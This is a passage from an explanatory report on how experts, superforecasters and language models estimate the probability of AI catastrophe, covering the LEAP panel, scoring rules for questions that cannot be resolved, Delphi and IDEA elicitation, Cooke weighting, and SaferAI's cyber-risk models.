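Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning and advises others not to. His case rests largely on Silver's forecast and on Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that two examples can't show whether the method usually helps. Businesses often use it to predict how many people will complete each step towards a purchase, and Kaufman says these predictions do pretty well. He adds that thinking through the steps helps people avoid being too optimistic about their plans. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the project's top forecasters used the method all the time.

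This evidence comes from practitioners' experience and doesn't compare the same people's accuracy with and without the steps. A shop can count how many visitors complete each step. Carlsmith instead multiplied six judgements, and only the first few could be checked before a catastrophe.

Splitting a forecast into parts should help most when people know more about the parts than about the whole. They plausibly do for the first two premises, because AI progress and companies' choices about what to build provide evidence. This is much less plausible for the fifth premise, which has no similar precedent and for which the superforecasters' figure was an eighth of Carlsmith's.

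Forecasters can also compare the product with a direct estimate of the overall probability, as Good Judgment asked the superforecasters to do in its survey. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, which may explain why he trusted the higher number, but the difference doesn't show which estimate is more accurate.

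## A standing expert panel and questions that cannot be scored

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people about once a month, and plans to do so for at least three years, so it can see whether individuals change their minds. By contrast, AI Impacts drew a new sample for each of its surveys, and the 2022 tournament lasted four months. In 2026 the institute also asked the panel about AI catastrophe, which raises the problem of how to reward honest answers when nobody may be around to check them.

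### Who sits on the panel

The surveys began in June 2025, and the institute published the first results that November. Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Each survey has five or six questions, which take the median expert 44 minutes, the median superforecaster 90 minutes and the median member of the public 29 minutes. Experts earn $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations.

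The institute wanted experts whom policymakers would likely consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at leading AI companies. It compiled lists of about 4,000 people, of whom about 7% took part. Others joined on a colleague's recommendation or because *Time* magazine had named them among the most influential people in AI. Participants were more likely than invitees to have ties to effective altruism (28% versus 14%) and less likely to work at a top AI laboratory (8% versus 18%).

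To correct for this, the institute gives more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. The weighting hardly changed the main results, so the surplus of effective altruists probably did not distort them much. But weighting corrects only for characteristics that the institute recorded. If the most worried laboratory staff were the least willing to join, giving their colleagues more weight would not make up for the missing opinions.

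### Disagreement, doubt and a shift upwards

The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts about AI progress that Murphy and colleagues compared, and more in 21%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts or expected slightly less progress. Individuals differed a great deal, but the four kinds of expert rarely differed much as groups, so knowing that someone is an economist does little to help predict their forecast.

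On many questions, respondents gave a range as well as a best guess. Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and mixed the curves into one for the whole panel. The variance of this mixture, a measure of its spread, is the average variance within each curve plus the variance between the curves' averages. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours and another expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance within each expert's curve is 10², or 100. The variance between the experts is also 100, because each expert's average lies 10 points from their joint average of 20%.

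LEAP's real answers split almost as evenly, with uncertainty within each person accounting for 49% of the variation on questions that allowed a range and disagreement between people for 51%. A policymaker who consults one expert will therefore miss about half of the panel's uncertainty, even if that expert is candid about their own doubts. The calculation covers the first three surveys, on topics such as electricity use and drug sales, but not the later questions about catastrophe.

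In its first survey, or "wave", the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is for technologies such as credit cards, level 8 for electricity, level 9 for agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, and level 10 for the rise of humans. The institute repeated the question in Wave 8, in April and May 2026.

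| Average expected level | Wave 1 (summer 2025) | Wave 8 (spring 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The averages for experts and superforecasters come from the same 264 people both times, so a change in participants cannot explain the rise. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', which halved the gap between them. But many individuals lowered their forecasts. While 15% of participants raised theirs by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

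Levels 9 and 10 together correspond roughly to transformative AI. In Wave 8, experts gave them a combined probability of 35% on average, and superforecasters gave them about 32%. The institute does not plan to score these answers, because it considers the levels inherently subjective.

### The panel's estimates of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasters estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, again defined as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years, under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while with rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

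| Median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These estimates are conditional. An expert who assumes neither scenario should give a figure between the two, so quoting 10% as the panel's p(doom) would be wrong.

The institute describes the difference as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The table also doesn't show how much risk the speed itself adds. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, illustrate this problem with mask mandates. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because they expect governments to impose a mandate only when an epidemic is severe. Similarly, rapid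 AI progress may be more likely if companies are racing and cutting corners. Some of the extra risk would then come from cutting corners, and slowing AI down might not remove it.

The forecasters did think speed mattered in itself. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that it would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

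AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, more than the LEAP experts gave even assuming rapid progress. For 2050, the LEAP experts' rapid-progress estimate equals the tournament experts' 5%. For 2030, it is higher (1% against 0.35%), even though the LEAP experts made their forecasts much closer to that date.

The lower figure for 2100 is not good evidence that experts have become less worried, because several other things could explain it. The tournament had only 29 AI experts, who had applied to take part, while LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists and gives less weight to effective altruists. The tournament's question did not ask people to assume any rate of progress. Its participants also spent months on their forecasts, in a year when AI was far less capable.

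Wave 9 also covered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters evidently think AI may well cause serious harm. They disagree with worried experts about harm on a vastly greater scale, such as the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

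Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The median expert and superforecaster thought that, if the event happens at all, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. The event could therefore test some of their beliefs within a decade, although an expensive computer failure that killed nobody would also count as the event.

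### Why nobody can pay for a correct forecast of doom

An accuracy prize can reward a forecast about 2030, but it does little for one about 2100 and can backfire for one about catastrophe. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a firm that pays someone to estimate its chance of going bankrupt next quarter, with the payment made afterwards and based on accuracy. The firm cannot pay if it goes bankrupt, so the forecaster earns the most by saying zero, whatever the real risk.

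Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes a catastrophe has probability q and reports p normally expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The first term covers the case in which the catastrophe happens. If nobody can collect or pay anything in that case, only (1 − q)p² remains, and the forecaster minimizes it by reporting zero.

Uncertainty about payment gives forecasters a reason to misreport only when the outcome itself determines whether anyone gets paid. If a coin toss determines whether the institute scores a forecast, both terms of the expected payment are halved and forecasters still do best by reporting honestly. In practice, the sums are so small that few people would lie for them. It probably matters more that a careful answer takes hours of thought that no accuracy prize can reward.

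One solution is to pay people immediately, based on how their answers compare with other people's. Lehmann reviews more than 25 such schemes, all of which depend on assumptions about the participants.

### Rewarding agreement

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used, rewards people for predicting another group's median answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate its main weakness with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. If two of them choose any one of these numbers, the third does best to choose it too.

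Forecasters will give the careful answer if they know that at least one of them, such as Anna, will always do the work, and if they expect everyone who does the work to reach the same answer. It is hard to expect such agreement about AI risk. In the 2023 project, sceptics and concerned experts studied the question for weeks and still ended about 20 percentage points apart. If each group had been paid for predicting the other's median, a sceptic's best answer would have been around 20%, even though sceptics did not believe that. The tournament avoided this problem only by not paying people for their own estimates.

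Reciprocal scoring could also discourage forecasters from using private information. A forecaster who has read a relevant article in an obscure language should expect to score better by ignoring it if the other group is unlikely to have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams would not help with an engineer's confidential knowledge of an unreleased AI model, because outsiders cannot discover it however many look. Insiders could therefore still be discouraged from using the evidence that makes their opinions most valuable.

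Karger and colleagues found reciprocal scoring about as accurate as ordinary scoring in an experiment where participants forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. That result concerned participants' best guesses. Participants also gave ranges, and on a measure that included these, people rewarded for matching superforecasters did significantly worse than people rewarded for being right (p = 0.03). By that measure, reciprocal scoring achieved about two thirds of ordinary scoring's improvement over a group with no reward for accuracy.

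Lehmann adds that the participants had to predict the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they could expect to know more than they did. The experiment does not show that two ordinary groups would do as well by predicting each other's forecasts.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Schemes that reward agreement give people with unusual opinions a reason to hide them. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to remove this incentive. Everyone gives their own answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. This part of the score is

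log(actual share / predicted share)

and another part rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

Suppose 30% of a panel say that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 10%, but the panel had predicted that only 20% would say so. People who gave this answer score log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41. The rest score log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13, although they are the majority. Panelists can expect to score better by answering honestly, because they treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think and so expect it to be more common than other people predict.

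This reasoning assumes a large group whose other members answer honestly. It also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Lehmann points out that people often start from very different beliefs. The assumption of shared beliefs fits AI risk badly, because sceptics and concerned experts seem to disagree about what normally happens when a powerful technology or a more intelligent species arrives. The method also works only with a fixed list of answers, so a panel would have to sort probabilities into bands, and estimates of 0.1% and 9% could fall into the same one.

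In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers told participants that honest answers would earn them the most but didn't explain the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". In a study by Barrage and Lee, 40% of students voted for a donation when the money was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. The assurance about honest answers reduced the hypothetical figure to 66%. This suggests that the assurance works, but participants might have responded the same way whatever formula the researchers used.

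The assurance is not always true, either, since a group can sometimes earn at least as much by coordinating on false answers. Gao and colleagues tested a related scheme called peer prediction and found that players quickly learned to do this, while people paid a flat fee were more honest. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of these schemes for science, policy or business yet.

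Even a scheme that worked perfectly would reveal only what people believe. If everyone on a panel shares a mistaken assumption about AI, they can all give honest but wrong answers and still be rewarded.

### The 23% that was not a probability

A forecaster can also predict what a panel will conclude after the event, a form of metaprediction that the institute can score by questioning the panel then. This has an advantage over predicting other people's current opinions, because the panel will have seen what happened. But the forecast shows what the forecaster expects of AI only if the forecaster trusts the panel to judge correctly.

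For one such question in Wave 1, participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could write a prize-worthy novel, outperform any freelance software engineer and complete years of research in days, weeks or months. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But participants had been asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose it in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

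titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed how far apart the two numbers can be. Take someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. This person thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% likely to choose it by mistake if it is not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.361, or 36%.

The same sum applies to shares of votes. If an expert expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 20% to choose it when progress is not, a predicted share of 23% implies that the expert gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If the expert instead expects 60% and 5%, the same prediction implies a chance of about 33%. The published figure could therefore be well above or well below what the experts believed.

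The best answer to a question about what share of a panel will choose an option also depends on how the institute scores it. titotal imagines a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 would if it were slow. With a 23% chance of rapid progress, the average is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 people, which is 37% of the panel. (titotal gives 20 people and 35%, which would fit an input of 11 instead of 13.) The average is the best answer if the penalty is the square of the error, as it is for LEAP's single-number forecasts. If the penalty were the size of the error, the best answer would be 13 people, or 23%.

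Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation during the survey, after reading several pages of scenario descriptions. One superforecaster, David Mathers, has said that he misread the question. The 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions, and we can't now separate them.

The institute accepted the criticism of its wording. The paper now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that progress was rapid. But the institute defended its choice of question on the grounds that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so it could not score a direct estimate of the probability. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, gave the example of a panellist who would call any outcome "rapid" but might still predict his colleagues' verdicts well. Karger also argued that the mistake had little effect on the paper's five main findings,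 each of which has other evidence behind it.

These are good reasons to include the question, but the answer still does not measure what experts believe. As titotal points out, a forecaster who gives the panel a 50% chance of choosing "rapid" may be unsure about AI, or may think that the panel will answer at random. titotal suggests asking experts for their own probabilities and, separately, for predictions about the panel. The institute could then score the predictions and learn what experts think from the direct answers, though the survey would be longer.

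In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute worded a similar question more clearly. It asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert answered 80%, and expected the agreement to come in 2050 if it comes. The 80% is clearly a probability, though it still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel.

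### How slow is "slow"?

Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario involved a great deal of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can write a song as good as a major record label's, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Bouchard argued that because the survey offered no slower scenario, this one could act as an anchor and make fast progress seem normal. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand.

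One of LEAP's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The reply addresses the logic of the question but not anchoring, which the institute could measure only by giving some respondents different scenarios. Bouchard's own estimate looks too confident, at least for software, since by May 2026 the best model could complete three-hour programming tasks with 80% success. Progress on robots is more doubtful, since users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a reliable household robot only in mid-2032.

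The disagreement also affects how to read the Wave 9 estimates of catastrophe, which use similar scenarios. The 2% risk by 2100 under slow progress assumes that AI keeps improving. Combining the conditional estimates into one figure also requires a probability for each scenario, which the 23% appeared to provide. If all slower scenarios carry the same 2% risk, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or 3.8%. Using the 4% chance implied by titotal's assumptions instead gives 2.3%.

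## Delphi studies and quantitative risk models

Long before anyone wanted probabilities for AI outcomes, nuclear engineers needed them for accidents that had never happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of this approach. Where there are too few recorded failures to calculate a probability, the industry asks specialists to estimate it, and researchers have developed strict procedures for collecting such estimates. In 2025, two teams applied procedures of this kind to AI. One asked a large panel about broad categories of harm, while the other asked a small panel for dozens of narrow estimates and calculated the risk from them.

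### How a structured panel works

Expert judgement entered science with the Delphi studies of the 1960s, according to Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment*. Members of a Delphi panel give estimates and reasons anonymously, see the group's answers, and revise their own, often more than once. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Repeated rounds also expose disagreements caused only by different understandings of the question.

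*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a variant of the Delphi method named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Panel members first investigate the question and give a private estimate. They then discuss the group's answers with a facilitator, who encourages them to share evidence and test each other's reasoning. Afterwards, each member makes a second private estimate, and an analyst combines the second estimates mathematically. The discussion is not meant to produce agreement, so by IDEA's standards the 2022 tournament did not fail just because its two groups still disagreed.

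IDEA also changes the form of the question. For a quantity, such as the number of hospitals that criminals will attack online next year, each person answers four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

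People give the lowest and highest plausible values first so that they don't anchor on their best guess. In the fourth question, they state how confident they are in their range, so they don't have to work out a 98% range, a task at which most people are badly overconfident. Hemming and colleagues report that this format reduces overconfidence. For the probability of a single event, IDEA drops the fourth question because people would have to state their confidence in a degree of belief. A p(doom) elicited this way would come with a lowest and a highest plausible value, but no stated confidence in that range.

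The protocol's developers also advise giving panels background material only after they make their first estimates, because people anchor on the numbers in it. The 2022 tournament did the opposite and included seven earlier estimates of AI risk in its reading material.

IDEA's developers tested it in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011. They found that using diverse groups and letting people examine each other's estimates helped. Groups using IDEA have also accurately predicted which research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*. The researchers could soon check the answers to all these questions. The results are good evidence that the procedure helps people use what they know, but a panel may not know enough about AI catastrophe for that to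 matter.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, about one true value in twenty will fall below their lowest figure and about one in twenty above their highest. A calibration score measures how easily chance could explain any departure from this pattern. An information score is higher for narrower ranges, because a very wide range, such as a bridge lasting between one and a thousand years, is likely to be correct but not very useful. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores.

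Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate on test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later examined 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions, in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020). They set the experts' weights using 80% of each study's questions and scored the results on the rest. The weighted panel beat the equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies, a result with less than a one in five million chance of occurring if weighting made no difference. When they randomly shuffled the answers among panel members, the large differences between good and bad experts disappeared, so those differences were not just luck.

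Most of the improvement in best guesses, however, came from using the experts' full ranges of uncertainty rather than from weighting the experts. Averaging the experts' middle values produced errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted method did. (Cooke and colleagues call this a 65% reduction in error, but it is a reduction of about 39%.) The errors from averaging middle values were also 1.46 times as large as those from combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Switching from equal weights to the weighted method reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

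In a food safety study, Cooke and colleagues asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined ranges was close to 200. Averaging the limits of people's ranges is no better than averaging their medians. If one expert is 90% sure that a number lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the limits gives a range of 5 to 6, which both think is very unlikely to contain the number.

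Applying Cooke's method to AI catastrophe would require test questions that resemble it. An analyst could ask AI experts to predict how AI systems will score on tests next year, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and estimates of long-run risk. Weights based on such questions would probably not change the panel's estimate much, and nobody could show that the change was in the right direction.

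### Four answers and three averages

Panels that give every expert equal weight still have to choose which type of average to use. Suppose four experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The table shows three ways to combine their answers, and how each result changes if one answer becomes more extreme.

| Method | Original answers | 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 50% becomes 90% |
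|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.0% | 14.0% | 24.0% |
| Median | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 5% means odds of about 0.053. To find the geometric mean of the four odds, multiply them and take the fourth root:

(0.001001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 1)^(1/4) = 0.0270

Converting back gives 0.0270 / 1.0270, or 2.6%.

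The mean is correct if each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right. It suits a government that must decide how much to spend on precautions but cannot tell which expert to believe. However, the most worried expert's estimate accounts for 12.5 of the mean's 14 percentage points, so a single careless answer can determine the result.

Using the median assumes that the middle of the group is the best guide. It doesn't matter how far away the other answers are, so exaggerated answers have little effect, but an expert who answered 90% because they had seen something the others had not would also have little effect. With four answers, the median depends partly on convention, because any figure between 1% and 5% has two answers on each side.

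Taking the geometric mean of odds makes sense if experts are as likely to set the odds ten times too high as ten times too low, since those errors then cancel out. It also gives consistent results for an event and its absence, in this case 2.6% for a catastrophe and 97.4% for none. The geometric mean of the probabilities gives 2.2% and 82.8%, which do not add up to 100%. The weakness of using the geometric mean of odds is that it is sensitive to tiny numbers. A single answer of zero makes the result zero, and some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave that answer for extinction from AI.

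A headline could therefore report the same four people's estimate as 14% (the mean) or 3% (the median). The tournament and LEAP published medians for catastrophe, while the largest Delphi study of AI risk published means.

### The study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report on that study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025 and covered 24 categories of risk, from toxic content to weapons. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. Experts rated only the categories they knew about, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters. For each category, they rated harm over the next five years by dividing 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

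The mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 categories. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, about one-sixtieth of the 21.5% figure.

The two studies defined catastrophe very differently. In the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people. In the Delphi study, harm was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in losses or did comparable damage of another kind, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, gives the 10% figure in its first takeaway but includes this definition only further down the page. A reader who stops at the takeaway could easily think the figure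 refers to something close to extinction.

The financial threshold is probably the easiest to reach. It equates $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per life, far less than the value safety regulators in rich countries use. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that every year. If losses are added up across years, a risk that costs $10 billion a year would get halfway to the new threshold in five years without getting worse.

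Superforecasters also give high probabilities when the threshold is this low. Their median was 70% for LEAP's question about an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. That question covers a longer period and requires far fewer deaths, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the 70% median suggests that most of the gap between the Delphi study's estimates and the tournament's comes from how each defines the event.

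Several other differences probably raised the Delphi figures. The 10% count is for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and companies take no additional precautions against AI risks, whereas the tournament's question included no such condition. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" precautions, the mean for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and only five categories stayed above 10%. Using means may also have raised the figures, since the experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe. Some experts had nominated themselves, and all rated their own specialities, which they may have been unusually worried about.

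The format may also have raised the probabilities. An expert who has no idea how harmful a risk will be, and so spreads the points evenly over the five levels, gives catastrophe 20%. Even with precautions, every category received at least 5% for catastrophe, including exposure to toxic content. None of the scale's ten areas of harm directly covered harm to AI systems themselves, and several experts said their ratings for that category reflected uncertainty about the question. Similar uncertainty may account for some of the probability in other categories, but the study can't show how much. Asking the same experts separately about a million deaths and 800 million deaths would be a better test of how much of the gap the definition explains.

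The count of 18 is also uncertain. The mean for false information was 12.8%, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 8.9% to 18.1%, so the category could easily have fallen below the 10% threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the scale could move categories across that threshold.

The 18 figures also cannot be combined into one, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If every catastrophe in the other categories also involved dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%. If the categories were instead independent and each had a 10% chance, it would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined probability and warn readers not to infer that it is high.

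### Many small estimates

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, divided the problem into parts, as nuclear engineers do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step procedure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The researchers first choose scenarios, each with a particular type of attacker, target and attack. They then break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Next, they estimate these factors for a world without useful AI, mostly from past incidents. They choose standard tests of AI's abilities and ask experts how each factor would change if AI could solve harder and harder tasks from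 those tests. Finally, they combine the answers in a computer simulation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is

100 × 20 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $50 million a year.

If AI increases every factor by 30%, the loss rises to about $143 million. Small increases multiply, as they did in Carlsmith's estimate. The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack in the model has several stages and succeeds only if all of them do. The experts therefore estimate the chance that each stage succeeds given that the previous one has.

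Splitting the problem makes each question easier to answer, but it also has drawbacks. Murray and colleagues point out that a list of specific routes will miss some that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate. Experts may also imagine different versions of the same stage, so that their combined answers don't describe any possible attack.

The researchers used human experts for only one of the nine scenarios, in which an organised criminal group demands ransoms from small businesses. Language models supplied the estimates for the others. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving reasons and answering IDEA's four questions for each of the 50 estimates. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop run by superforecasters, and answered again. The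 fourth IDEA question makes more sense here than it would for extinction, because criminals attempt these attacks many times and someone could measure the share that succeed.

For each run of the simulation, the computer picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. Someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about all of them, and mixing experts within a run would hide this. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so the method treats them as equally likely to be right, as taking the mean does.

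### What the nine experts' answers looked like

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the AI tasks became harder. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no fixed limit. The estimates of total loss were therefore lopsided, with a mean higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results. The mean of 14% in the four-expert example is likewise higher than three of the four answers.

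Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts expressed more uncertainty when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's mean. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were almost as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed.

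That could be a sign of overconfidence, but an expert who knows something the others don't should be both far from the group and confident. The measure doesn't capture accuracy either, since the whole group could be wrong. It would be more worrying if the same experts also did badly on test questions like Cooke's, but the published results don't include this comparison.

Some answers suggest confusion. One expert gave identical estimates for a factor at all five levels of AI ability. The expert may have believed that AI makes no difference to that factor, or may have been tired after dozens of similar questions. Another expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline for attackers without it. This would mean that AI makes that part of the threat smaller, so the expert had probably overlooked the baseline. With only nine people on the panel, one such mistake can noticeably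 change the result.

To test whether expert review catches errors, the researchers sent a cybersecurity specialist 12 baseline probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The specialist objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer and shows only that the reviewer could spot planted mistakes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that specialists who review a finished model may anchor on its numbers, and suggest that several experts build their own models and compare them.

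### From yearly losses to catastrophe

Detail can make these models look more precise than they are. Five factors form ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors form 45. Most current models assume that the factors are independent, as Jackson and colleagues note, but an AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others. Participants at their workshop of 22 experts also warned that a model covering a few scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can help compare precautions but can't show that an AI system is safe.

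The estimates are also of average yearly damage, which is a poor guide to rare disasters. Two threats can both cost $1 billion a year on average, one through thousands of small thefts and the other through a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion collapse. The results therefore can't be converted into a p(doom). Murray and colleagues say experts find it hard to allow for rare, extreme losses when estimating an average, and recommend modelling them separately. They also advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, even for cybercrime.

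An advantage of narrower estimates is that events can contradict them. If a model predicts that AI will increase losses from an attack tenfold, and good records show that losses hardly changed, its makers have reason to revise it. Even this check is difficult, because victims often keep attacks secret and sources disagree widely about the damage.

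## Language models as forecasters of AI catastrophe

SaferAI used language models in place of experts for eight of its nine cybercrime scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute now uses them to forecast AI catastrophe. On 11 September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website that publishes new estimates every week. AI systems have become about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but it is much less clear that this skill carries over to AI catastrophe.

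### Four models and their median

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, with only one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its main sources, according to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The institute publishes the unweighted median, which is the average of the middle two answers.

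| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | AIRO models (September 2026) | LEAP experts (May–June 2026) | AI experts in the tournament (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.35% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 12% |

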